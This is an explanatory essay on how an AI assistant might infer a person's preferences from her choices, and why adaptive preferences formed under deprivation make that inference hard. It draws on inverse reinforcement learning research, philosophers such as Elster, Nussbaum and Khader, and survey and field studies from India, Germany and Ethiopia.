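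Uncertainty can lead a machine to ask questions. Suppose that serving the right size of meal is worth 1 and serving the wrong size is worth −1. Asking Asha first lowers the value by 0.1, but she always answers truthfully, so asking and then serving the right size is worth 0.9. After two small plates, the assistant from the earlier example is 88% sure that she likes them. Serving a small meal without asking then has an expected value of 0.76, so the assistant should ask. After three small plates it is 95% sure and the expected value is just above 0.9, so it should serve the small meal without asking.

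The assistant's uncertainty thus protects Asha only while it lasts, which may not be long. The assistant has considered two hypotheses, and neither describes a woman who would like more food but leaves it for her children. After repeatedly seeing her small plates, it can become very confident in whichever of these two wrong hypotheses fits better. The game also assumes that the human knows θ, so it cannot represent someone who has yet to find out what she likes.

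### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited data, behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, because adding the same number to every reward, or multiplying them all by 2, leaves the person's ranking of outcomes unchanged. Observing the person in more situations removes some of the remaining ambiguity. If Asha stops soaking beans once soaking has a reward of −2, a bean dinner must be worth at most 2.22 to her. But *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and still describes the problem as ill-posed, and researchers still add criteria to choose between reward functions.

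People's mistakes create a deeper ambiguity. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks that even with an unlimited computer and a table of what someone would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knows how to extract even a reasonable approximation of what she wants. A machine with a perfect model of her behaviour could imitate her, including her mistakes. To do better than she does, it would need to identify those mistakes, so Christiano calls the model of her errors "the main affair". He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be enough for designing a city.

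Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this worry is justified. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which covers all the reasoning, good or bad, that leads from what she wants to what she does. Together they must produce her observed policy π, so p(R) = π. Any reward function fits any policy, because some planner produces that policy whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, then, her behaviour rules out no reward function. A machine that doesn't know her reward function can therefore serve her badly, because whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

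When several theories fit the data, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They describe three absurd explanations that are very simple by this measure.

| Planner | Reward function | Applied to Asha |
|---|---|---|
| Does π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and acts out of pure habit |
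| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | She wants to do exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | She hates everything she does and always picks the worst option |

Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Asha's behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each of these adds only a few lines of code to it, so all three are among the simplest explanations available. A fourth problem is that one can take any sensible explanation, reverse every reward, and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two reversals cancel out, leaving the behaviour unchanged, and they barely lengthen the program. Simplicity therefore can't determine whether Asha likes eating or hates it.

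Opposite rewards can also fit ordinary behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and stays in against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have inferred from his confidence that his cards are better. Someone who could inspect her reasoning might be able to tell the difference, but would first have to know which thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

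Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how far each choice departs from what the person wants. This is a conjecture, and weaker than the rest of their case against simplicity. The true explanation might be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate behaviour as complicated as a human's. But even then, its reversed version would be almost as short.

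A natural reply is that nobody relies on simplicity alone to interpret people. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. An observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies will suspect a mistake. Bayesian theory of mind combines observed actions with prior information about people's beliefs and desires in this way. Russell's assumption that people usually choose correctly when the choice is obvious is also prior information, and it is enough to reject the claim that Asha always picks the worst option.

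Armstrong and Mindermann would agree, since they want researchers to look for such assumptions. They argue that observing behaviour alone can't supply these assumptions, which they call normative because they determine what counts as a mistake. People don't fully agree on what counts as one. In experiments that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, people differed over which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

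The reply therefore shows how inverse reinforcement learning can rule out the absurd explanations, but it helps less with Asha. A small appetite, a habit of wanting little and a wish to feed her children are all normal human psychology, so we can't tell which applies to her from general knowledge about people without more information about her.

### Learning from someone who is still learning

People often find out what they like by trying things, so their early choices can be poor evidence of what they will turn out to want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study an observer who sees such a person's actions but not the rewards she receives. How the person learns affects what the observer can infer.

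Suppose first that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average loss from not always taking the best action shrinks towards zero. An observer can do almost as well as she does by assuming at each step that her last action was the best one. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the other actions. The proof uses a person who always takes the same action. She may value only that action or value all of them equally. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, so watching her for longer doesn't reduce the observer's error.

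The observer can learn more if her choices settle into the Boltzmann pattern, because she then keeps choosing inferior options at a rate that depends on how much worse they are. If she ends up choosing porridge 80% of the time and bread 20%, and β is 1, the gap in reward is again ln 4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the whole reward function by counting her choices, apart from a constant added to every reward, as long as she has tried every option. They conjecture that a similar guarantee holds when the observer's accuracy is measured by how well he predicts her choices.

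Asha seems to be in the same position as the person in the impossibility proof. If she always takes the smallest plate when larger ones are available, the no-regret assumption supports at most the conclusion that the smallest is at least as good for her purposes as the others. How much she would gain or lose from a larger plate remains unknown.

A person's preferences can also be easier to infer while she is still learning. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) simulates a person who presses one of two buttons and receives an apple or a banana. In the extreme case, each button is equally likely to give either fruit. Someone who knows this has no reason to favour either button, so her choices reveal nothing about which fruit she prefers. Someone who doesn't know it may press the same button again after getting an apple and switch after getting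 a banana, which shows that she prefers apples.

However, the observer has to take into account that she is learning. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, Giles and Chan tested a program on 181 attempts by a simulated learner, with the program assuming that her behaviour was fixed. It gave the true reward function a probability barely above its initial 4%. Programs that assumed she was learning usually did much better, even when they were wrong about exactly how she learned. These programs relied on changes in her behaviour, and an assistant that has only ever seen Asha take the smallest plate has no such changes to learn from.

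## What adaptive preferences are, and when they are a problem

People's preferences sometimes adapt to their options. Someone who could never have a large plate may stop wanting one, and then she will take a small plate even when a large one is available. The Boltzmann formula leaves this out because it keeps a person's choice set separate from her reward function. In the formula, a change in her options can change what she picks, but not how much she values each option.

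Most preferences adapt a little. People like the food they grew up with, and they stop hoping for careers they have no talent for. Hardly anyone thinks these preferences should be ignored, so philosophers have looked for a way to tell harmless adaptations from troubling ones. Some look at how a person came to have the preference, and others at how it affects her life.

### The fox and the grapes

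The social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, introduced the term "adaptive preferences" with a fable from Aesop and La Fontaine. A hungry fox sees grapes that hang too high for him, tells himself that they are sour, and stops wanting them. Elster used the story against utilitarians who judge social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. These utilitarians would see no loss if someone kept the fox away from the grapes, since he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them. If everyone's wants shrank to fit whatever was available, every policy would satisfy people equally well, and their wants would give no reason to choose one over another.

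For Elster, a preference is adaptive if a person's belief that the alternative is out of reach has caused it through a process she doesn't notice. He distinguishes this from several other ways of coming to want what one can get, including character planning, in which a person deliberately changes her own tastes. The fox in the fable of the sour grapes, for example, could have admitted that the vine was too high and cultivated a taste for blackberries. Elster thinks character planning leaves a person's autonomy intact. It usually raises her opinion of what she can have, whereas unnoticed adaptation usually lowers her opinion of what she can't have, often by more than the situation requires.

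Learning can also look like adaptation. A woman who moves from a village to a city may come to prefer the city because she has found out what it is like. If so, she will probably still prefer it after moving back, because she still knows what it is like. An adapted preference tends to reverse when the options change back, so if someone lowered the vine, the fox would presumably want the grapes again. In precommitment, unlike adaptation, the preference comes before the limit on options. A dieter who throws out the candy, for example, is limiting her options to suit a preference she already had.

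Elster objects to adaptive preferences because he thinks they undermine autonomy. But he defines autonomy only as a "mere residual", what remains after removing the desires that irrational processes have shaped. Colburn (2011) points out in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that this makes the objection circular. Elster can't explain what is wrong with the fox's change of mind by appealing to an ideal that he defines as the absence of such changes.

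### Contentment with very little

*What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) recounts how Amartya Sen, who came to the subject through the study of poverty, argued against theories that measure people's needs by their satisfaction. He used figures from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine, when 48.5% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent" but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows were more often malnourished. A government that gave healthcare to the people who complained would have favored the widowers.

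The widows may have come to want less, thought it improper to complain, or compared themselves only with other widows. The figures don't show which explanation is right, but under any of them, the widows' answers were a poor guide to who needed a doctor.

Martha Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, describes malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They didn't protest about the water or think of themselves as malnourished until a government programme set out to raise their awareness. Afterwards they were much less content, and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor from the local government. Anyone who judged the programme by the women's satisfaction would conclude that it had failed.

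The women may always have preferred clean water and only just learned that they might get it by asking. In that case, the programme corrected their beliefs about their options without changing their preferences. Silence about a bad water supply is consistent with both explanations, just as Asha's small plate is consistent with several.

Even if the women's preferences did change, their case differs from the fox's because he wanted the grapes before he gave them up, while they may never have expected anything better than what they had. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* treats Elster's notion as one type of adaptation, in which a person rejects an aspiration because she can't fulfil it. Someone can also adapt by never forming the aspiration.

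Nussbaum therefore judges a preference by what it is for, however it arose. An adult who no longer dreams of being the world's best opera singer has adapted to reality, perhaps without noticing, and is usually better off for it. In her view, an adaptation is a problem only if it leads people to prefer things they ought not to. Her argument draws on videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show women their options. If the videos had taught women to hide indoors all day or accept beatings, nobody would say their preferences had improved. We approve of the videos because we already think that self-respect and earning one's own living are good.

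This approach requires an account of what people should want, and Nussbaum supplies a list of central capabilities, which are real opportunities for things like bodily health. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* notes that this too risks circularity, because Nussbaum draws up the list by consulting people with reliable preferences, but counts preferences as reliable only if they favour what is on the list. The paper proposes asking instead whether someone had an opportunity before she rejected it. A woman who joins a religious order may want few material comforts, and so may a woman whose society has never allowed her any. The first woman's preference is good evidence of what people need for a decent life if she had other options and knew about them, but the second woman's isn't.

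### Two more tests

Colburn tries to repair Elster's account without a list of goods. He agrees that something is wrong when preferences form without people's knowledge, but this can't be the whole problem, because desires for food and sleep usually arise unconsciously too. For Colburn, the problem is that some preferences have a covert explanation, meaning one that would no longer be correct once the person knew about it.

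Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes pictures of ice cream on the screen too briefly for anyone to see, and in the interval people want ice cream. If a woman in the audience finds out about the trick, she may think of her own reasons for wanting some, or she may come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the trick alone no longer explains a preference she sincerely holds. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because he can't reach them. Colburn defines autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly, and he thinks that a person whose preferences have covert explanations isn't fully deciding for herself.

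Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with such preferences. The reply has some merit. A man may love the songs of his youth mainly because he heard them so often, yet sincerely believe they are better than anything recorded since. His taste may well have a covert explanation, but it is still a good guide to what to play at his birthday party.

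The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), combines facts about a person's life with a prediction about her. In her account, a preference is adaptive in the troubling sense if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing.
2. She formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing.
3. She might be persuaded to change it if she examined it and her conditions improved.

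Khader's test is narrower than Nussbaum's in one respect, because it doesn't count a preference as adaptive if the person would keep it under better conditions, however odd it looks to an outsider.

### Four people

The tests of Elster, Colburn and Khader give different results for the fox and for three people. The first is a servant who has worked in the same house since she was nine, eats what the family leaves, and says she wants nothing else. The second is a sprinter whose knees have given out, and who now spends her days gardening and doesn't miss the track. The third is a man born deaf who would turn down an operation that would let him hear.

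| | Did an unavailable option change the preference unnoticed? | Does the cause have to stay hidden? | Does the preference go against basic flourishing, and might it change in better conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | Yes | Yes | Only if he has nothing else to eat |
| Servant | Perhaps, if she once wanted more | Only if she couldn't admit the cause and keep the preference | Probably |
| Retired athlete | Possibly | No | No |
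| Deaf man | Probably not, if he never wanted to hear | Probably not | Disputed |

La Fontaine's fox is almost dying of hunger. If he has no other food, his indifference to the grapes is bad for him, and it would probably disappear if someone lowered the vine. If he had already eaten, he would have deceived himself only about food he didn't need. Elster and Colburn would find the same fault in him in both cases, but on Khader's account his preference is a problem only if he needs the food.

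Whether the servant is like the fox depends on her history. If she longed to go to school at nine, and the longing faded without her noticing because she had no chance of going, she is much like the fox. If it never occurred to her that she could go to school, she had no such desire to lose. Colburn's test depends on what she can admit to herself. Her preference has a covert explanation if she believes that she serves because service is a fine way to live, but would stop believing it once she saw that she had no alternative. It doesn't if she says that she accepted the work because there was nothing else.

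She is equally underfed whichever of these stories is true. Colburn describes a woman who is always hungry and deliberately develops a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much of it as possible. He classes this as character planning, though he allows that something may still be wrong with her situation. Tests that look only at how a preference arose are therefore seriously limited as a guide to how much food to provide, because a starving woman can pass them and someone who has talked himself out of a luxury can fail. Khader's test is more useful here because it takes the servant's hunger into account.

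The athlete is an easier case. She may have grown fond of gardening without noticing, because she could no longer run, so her preference might count as adaptive in Elster's sense. But she can cheerfully say that she took up gardening because of her knees, and enjoy it no less. She would be more like the fox if she claimed that running had never been worth the effort.

### Why disability is contested

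Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, argues that many disabled people flourish without goods that Nussbaum considers central, such as bodily health or the use of the senses. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* reports the argument, Nussbaum's list implies that a physically disabled person lacks at least one central good, so a disabled life is always worse than a similar life without the disability. Nussbaum would then have to dismiss a preference for a disabled life as a coping mechanism. Barnes argues that this approach leads to the common assumption that a deaf person who is happy to be deaf must have made the best of a misfortune.

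Barnes would distrust preferences that result from social wrongs, such as an abused wife's, but would trust people who are content with features that are part of who they are. Being gay can make someone's life harder, yet we don't conclude that a man who is glad to be gay is deceiving himself. Barnes regards disability as such a feature, so a deaf man who is glad to be deaf should get the same trust.

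*What are Adaptive Preferences?* agrees with Barnes about the deaf man but gives a different reason. Deaf people lose important opportunities mainly because hearing people have designed schools and workplaces for themselves. If others removed those barriers, he would have every central capability, including the use of his senses, which doesn't require having all five. He therefore gives up nothing that a decent life requires by refusing the operation. Chronic pain and severe paralysis are different, since no social change would restore everything they take away. In those cases, the paper would not use a person's contentment as evidence of what people in general are entitled to, but it wouldn't call her irrational either.

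The deaf man has never heard anything, so a sceptic could say that he doesn't know what he is refusing. But most hearing people who are sure they would hate to be deaf have never been deaf. People who lost their hearing as adults have experienced both, but they have also had time to adapt, so a sceptic can discount their testimony too. A man can be right to value being deaf without this settling whether he would have been better off hearing. An observer who only wants to know whether to offer him the operation can accept his refusal without settling that question.

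### In defence of adapted preferences

Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers dismiss adapted preferences entirely. Breakey distinguishes deliberately scaling back one's desires, which some ancient Greek philosophers recommended as a way to be content, from the resignation of people who have learned to think of themselves as worthless.

In 2009, before his exchange with Colburn, Bruckner argued that many preferences that philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Ordinary preferences give a person some reason to act on them, though other considerations can outweigh it. Bruckner argues that we should presume the same of adapted preferences, and he distinguishes the good ones from the bad by whether the person endorses them after thinking about them. If the athlete thinks about her love of gardening and endorses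 it, she has good reason to garden.

The servant may endorse her preference too, but that is less reassuring. Colburn describes a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman was brought up to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. If she reflects, she may side with obedience, although her reluctance seems more her own. Bruckner accepts that not every kind of reflection is enough, but thinks requiring full information about every alternative would be far too demanding.

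In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017), Dale Dorsey argues that when we should disregard an adapted preference, the reason is some fault other than the adaptation itself, and we should disregard a preference with the same fault even if it had never adapted to anything. This fits the four cases fairly well. The fox has a false belief about the grapes, and the servant doesn't get enough to eat. The athlete may have adapted as much as either of them, but there is nothing wrong with her preference.

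One possible reply to Dorsey is that adaptation sometimes has a fault of its own. Luc Bovens, whose proposal Colburn mentions, holds that in cases of sour grapes a person changes her preference about a particular thing without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable. The fox still likes ripe fruit and the grapes look ripe, so his new opinion of them doesn't fit his own standards. This reply works for the fox but helps much less with the servant, whose preferences may be entirely consistent if her standards have fallen along with her wants.

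### The charge of disrespect

Calling someone's preference adaptive can be insulting, particularly when a comfortable outsider says it about a poor woman. Khader warns against treating deprived people as though they couldn't judge their own lives. People with bad options often choose sensibly among them. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* applies her point to the Indian widows. A mother who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or she may expect them to look after her when they grow up. Neither reason suggests poor judgement. Her problem is a lack of food, and trying to improve her preferences would not address it.

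The same paper separates two complaints that critics of adaptive preferences tend to confuse: that a preference is a poor guide to what is good for the person who has it, and that it is a poor guide to what people are owed. The fox's preference is a poor guide only to his own good, because nobody owes him grapes. If a kidnap victim has grown attached to her captor and doesn't want to leave, her preference is a poor guide both to her own good and to what she is owed. The hungry mother may be doing the best she can for herself and her family, but her willingness to eat little is no reason to give women like her a smaller share of food or healthcare.

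This distinction answers much of the charge of disrespect, because a government that ignores the mother's low demands when it allocates food need not claim to know her interests better than she does. Similarly, a household assistant could respect Asha's decision to take the small plate tonight without using her small plates to decide how much food the household needs.

### What a learning system would have to know

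If Asha has come to want little, her choices look just like those of a woman with a small appetite, so the assistant would need evidence beyond her choices to apply any of the tests for adaptive preferences.

To apply Elster's test, the assistant would need to know what she used to want, what she could have had at the time, and whether she noticed the change. Records that begin after her preference settled contain none of this. She might remember wanting more, but she can't report a process she didn't notice.

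To apply Colburn's test, the assistant would have to predict whether she would still prefer small plates, and for the same reasons, if she knew why she had come to prefer them. It could offer her an explanation and see how she responded. But if she changed her mind, the assistant wouldn't know whether the explanation was correct or merely persuasive.

Khader's conditions require some facts that are easier to check, such as whether Asha is undernourished and how much food was available when she formed her habits. They also require an account of basic flourishing, which the designers would have to supply and defend, and a prediction of what she would want in circumstances she may never have known. The proposal in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* requires less, since it depends mainly on whether she had a real opportunity to eat well before she settled for small meals. For Bruckner's test, the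 assistant would need to know what she thinks of her own preference after reflecting on it, which a five-star rating for a meal plan doesn't show.

If Dorsey is right, the assistant may not need to find out whether she has adapted. It could look directly for whatever would make her preference a bad guide. Since it plans meals, the obvious thing to check is whether she is getting enough to eat.

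## Telling a taste from a missing option and from adaptation

If Asha did not take a large plate, she may dislike large plates, there may have been none to take, or she may have adapted and stopped wanting one. An assistant can tell a dislike from a missing plate by looking in the cupboard. Adaptation is harder to detect, because someone who has stopped wanting large plates behaves just like someone who never liked them.

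### Five small plates

As before, β is 1 and the reward gap between the two sizes is 1. When both sizes are in the cupboard, the Boltzmann formula gives Asha a 73% chance of taking a small plate if she prefers small ones and a 27% chance if she prefers large ones. The first figure is e (about 2.72) times the second, so each small plate she takes multiplies the odds that she prefers small ones by e. Five in a row multiply the odds by e⁵, or about 148, so an assistant that started with even odds is now more than 99% sure that she prefers small plates.

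If the cupboard holds only small plates, the odds should stay even, whether she takes five of them or five thousand.

An assistant that doesn't know what is in the cupboard can treat the cupboard's contents as a second unknown. Suppose it starts with a 50% chance that large plates are there, whatever Asha's taste. The probability of seeing five small plates in a row is then as follows.

| | She prefers small plates | She prefers large plates |
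|---|---|---|
| Both sizes are available | 0.209 | 0.001 |
| Only small plates are available | 1 | 1 |

All four combinations started out equally likely, so the assistant divides each number by their total, 2.21. It is then 90% sure that there are no large plates and only 55% sure that Asha prefers small ones. As the run of small plates gets longer, its confidence about her taste falls towards 50%. With β at 1, even a woman who prefers small plates would take a large one about a quarter of the time if she could, so a long unbroken run suggests that there are no large plates. With a much higher β, she would almost never take a large one, and the assistant's confidence that she prefers small plates would settle at about 67%. Either way, its confidence stays far below 148 to 1, which it reached only by assuming that it knew her options.

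### When the assistant has the wrong list of options

People can also lack an available option because they don't notice it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches her eye. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

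Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's real one, and by whether the best option across both lists was available to her. Five classes remain after they set aside cases in which she picks an option missing from the robot's list, because the robot would then detect that its list was wrong and could fall back on some safe behaviour.

To measure the effect of these errors, Freedman and colleagues simulated a person showing a robot how to cross a grid of 20 by 20 squares, some of them containing lava. The robot was given the value she placed on reaching the goal in the far corner, and had to infer from her route how she felt about lava and about each extra step. For each class of error, they generated six random pairs of lists in each of four grids. They then calculated the robot's regret, which is the reward it lost compared with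 a robot given her real options. Regret is negative if the wrong list happened to help.

| Class | What the robot's list contains | Did she have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All her options and some she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of her options and some she lacked | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All her options and some she lacked | No | 0.228 |
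| B3 | Some of her options and some she lacked | No | 2.059 |

There is no class B1, because a robot that lists only options she had can't list a better one she lacked. The median regret was zero in every class, since a wrong list usually changed the robot's beliefs too little to change its route. The averages come mostly from occasional large failures. In class B3, one run out of 24 had a regret of 24.7, which accounts for half of the average.

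The figures for A1 and A2 mirror each other because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other. If the person would choose the same route from either list, the robot gains from one error exactly what it loses from the other. A wrong list can also help by luck. If Asha does prefer small plates and has no others, an assistant that wrongly assumes there are large ones in the cupboard becomes 148 to 1 sure of her true preference.

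In the worst B3 cases, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. In one example, the person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list of her options leaves out the route she rejected and includes shorter routes with less lava. Her choice is the longest route on that list and has the most lava, so the robot infers that she prefers longer routes and more lava.

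B2 errors are usually milder. The robot's list then includes everything the person turned down, so if she had at least two options, the list normally contains something worse than her choice, and the robot learns something true from that. Asha has only one option. She would like a large plate but has only small ones, so an assistant that imagines she could choose either size makes a B2 error. Her one real option is the worst on its list, so the assistant also learns the opposite of the truth, that she prefers small plates.

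Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth grid. Because "goal" can mean "end", the simulated person considered only routes that finished at the goal. The robot's list also included a route that avoided the lava altogether but never reached the goal. She would have preferred this route had she thought of it. Instead, she demonstrated a long route through lava, and the robot inferred that she had rejected the better one. Although the lists differed by only one route, the robot's regret was 0.666, about three times the B2 average.

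Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of listing too many options, because this makes A2 errors more likely and B3 errors less likely. This advice suits people who usually have their best option, but someone in poverty often lacks it, and a longer list then makes a B2 error more likely. The experiments can't show how often each error would happen in real life, because they used random lists, which Freedman and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. Their other suggestion, which is safer for Asha, is that a robot look for choices that seem odd given its list and then check the list with the person.

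### Inferring the limits on someone's behaviour

A program can also try to work out a person's limits from what she does. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines inverse constraint learning as a problem in which the program already knows the person's reward function and looks for the constraint on her behaviour. The program works out how someone with that reward would behave, compares this with what she did, and marks as off limits the situations that best distinguish the two. It then works out the best behaviour within those limits and compares again. For example, if a driver in a hurry always goes round a field, the program will conclude that she can't or mustn't drive across it.

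If an assistant knew that Asha would like a large plate, it could use this method to infer that she has none. If it knew instead what was in the cupboard, it could infer her taste. But it can't infer both from her plates alone, as the calculation with two unknowns showed.

Better data can help. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a program that selects informative demonstrations, since older methods may need a great many. It learned complicated constraints for a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm without needing examples of anyone breaking them, which matters when breaking a constraint means a crash. The equivalent for Asha would be to watch her somewhere her options are different, such as at a wedding with plenty of food.

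*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers skilled people whose controls don't let them move a robot as efficiently as it could move by itself. A robot that copied them would learn their detours. The paper's method instead rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal, and relies on that reward only in situations similar enough to the ones people demonstrated. With this method, the robot found more efficient solutions than with standard imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning.

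This works because the demonstrations make the goal clear even when they reach it by a poor route. Asha's dinners may not make her goal clear, because if she has never had enough to eat, no meal in the assistant's records shows how much would be enough for her. These methods also assume that a constraint limits what people do without changing what they want.

### Why better predictions don't help with adaptation

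Suppose someone puts large plates in the cupboard, Asha knows about them, and there is plenty of food for everyone. She still takes a small plate five days in a row. The assistant now has the right list of options, so it is justified in putting the odds that she prefers small plates at 148 to 1. It also predicts her next choice as well as the formula allows.

All this holds whether she has always had a small appetite or has learned to want little. In both cases her reward function now gives 1 to a small plate and 0 to a large one, so the assistant is right about her options and her preferences. It makes a mistake if it then treats an accurate prediction of what she will take as a measure of what is good for her. More data about her plates would improve the prediction without correcting that mistake.

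Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, explains why people might adapt in this way. Someone with little hope of a better life can spare herself disappointment by "cutting desires to shape" and taking pleasure in small mercies. She then seems fairly well off by any measure of happiness or satisfied desire, but she is still underfed. Sen adds that low demands can make the deprivation worse, because a woman who attaches little value to her own welfare will tend to get a smaller share of what the household has. Asha's modest wants could therefore be a cause of her small share of food as well as a result of it.

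### Do deprived people complain less?

Sen's best-known evidence is the 1944 survey at Singur, near Calcutta, in which far more widowers than widows complained about their health. The results appeared in Lal and Seal (1949), *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. A passage by Nussbaum, quoted in course notes from Pomona College, gives 45.6% for the widowers instead of 48.5%, but also gives 2.5% for the widows.

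The discrepancy is tiny compared with the gap between the sexes. A bigger weakness is that Nussbaum infers the widows' real condition from the general tendency of widows to be especially deprived of healthcare and food, which doesn't establish how ill these particular women were. Answers from a single year also can't show that anyone's standards had fallen, because they don't include what the widows would have said before.

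*Association between poor self-reported health and unmarried status among adults* summarises several more recent studies in which Indian widows reported worse health than married women. The 1944 Bengal study compared widows with widowers, so the findings don't contradict each other, but the newer ones make it hard to treat the widows of 1944 as typical.

Sen also made a broader argument by comparing Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest and were the most literate, yet they reported the most illness, while people in Bihar, which had poor schools and clinics, reported very little. Sen concluded that people with less education and medical care are less likely to recognise their own illnesses. In *Morbidity in India since 1944*, Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017) used a 2014 national survey to test whether individuals follow the same pattern. They found the reverse, with people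 of lower social and economic status reporting more illness. They also describe an earlier analysis by Subramanian and colleagues, in which people with no schooling were about 2.5 times as likely as those with the most schooling to say they had been ill in the past 15 days. However, a study within Kerala found that the highest-spending households were 41% more likely to report illness than the lowest-spending ones.

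These results refute the simple claim that deprived people report less illness, but they don't show that deprived people judge their health by the same standards as everyone else. Suppose 60% of poor people are ill and half of those say so, while 20% of rich people are ill and all of them say so. The poor then report more illness than the rich, 30% against 20%, even though they underreport it and the rich don't.

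To find out whether people judge their health by different standards, researchers need to know how healthy they actually are. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used a 1995–96 survey that asked older people to rate their health and also recorded objective signs of disability and illness. They found that a woman's region generally had a significant effect on how she perceived her health. This supports Sen's view that surroundings affect people's standards, though it doesn't show that any woman lowered hers.

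### Do people get used to poverty?

Researchers can observe adaptation more directly by following the same people for years. Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi (2016), in *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data*, did this with almost 54,000 people in Germany, who rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10 in surveys between 1985 and 2012. They counted people as poor if their household income, adjusted for household size, was below 60% of the national median. They then compared each person's satisfaction before and during a first spell of poverty.

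Satisfaction fell by about 0.2 to 0.3 points when people became poor and generally stayed down while they were poor. It partly recovered among women who had been poor for at least five years, but the recovery came from those who were 60 or older when they became poor. Some of them may have been getting over a husband's death.

This is good evidence that people in a rich country don't quickly get used to losing income. It has less bearing on people who have never had much, because Clark and colleagues needed to see each person enter poverty, so this part of their analysis left out anyone who was already poor when the records began. Long spells of poverty were also rare. Among women, fewer than 300 of about 4,600 spells lasted five years or more. Satisfaction also isn't the same as preference, since someone may be unhappy about being poor and still have stopped wanting particular things she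 can't afford.

Repeated measurements can also make preferences seem to change when they haven't. In a free-choice experiment, psychologists ask people to rate several items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. If the chosen item's rating goes up and the rejected one's goes down, choosing seems to have changed what people like. The economist Keith Chen and the psychologist Jane Risen objected in 2010 that ratings can shift this way even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise.

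For example, suppose a woman likes one poster at 7 and another at 5, but happens to rate both at 6. She will probably choose the one she likes at 7. If her second ratings are accurate, a gap of 2 appears, although the choice only revealed a preference she already had. A better experiment would have a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap in this group can't be an effect of the choice, so only a larger gap in the original group would show that choosing changes preferences.

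### Showing people that more is possible

If people want little because they think little is possible, showing them that more is possible might change what they want. In *The Future in Mind*, Bernard, Dercon and colleagues (2026) tested this in Doba, a remote and very poor district of Ethiopia. In 2010 they surveyed 1,152 households in 64 villages and randomly invited some of them to watch four 15-minute documentaries. The films were about people from similar places who had escaped poverty through planning and hard work. One had started by carrying heavy loads of flour to sell, and another had spent three years saving for a water pump. A second group of households watched an Ethiopian entertainment programme, and a third only answered the surveys. Nobody received money or equipment.

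Five years later, Bernard and colleagues tracked 96% of the households. Those who had seen the documentaries worked about an hour more per day on their farms. They spent about 36% more on their children's education, and twice as many of their children had completed primary school. They had 29% more durable goods, such as phones and household equipment, and had been short of food for 1.5 fewer weeks in the previous year. Their spending on consumption had not changed. The households that watched the entertainment programme did no better than those that watched nothing, so the effects didn't come from the outing or from meeting outsiders.

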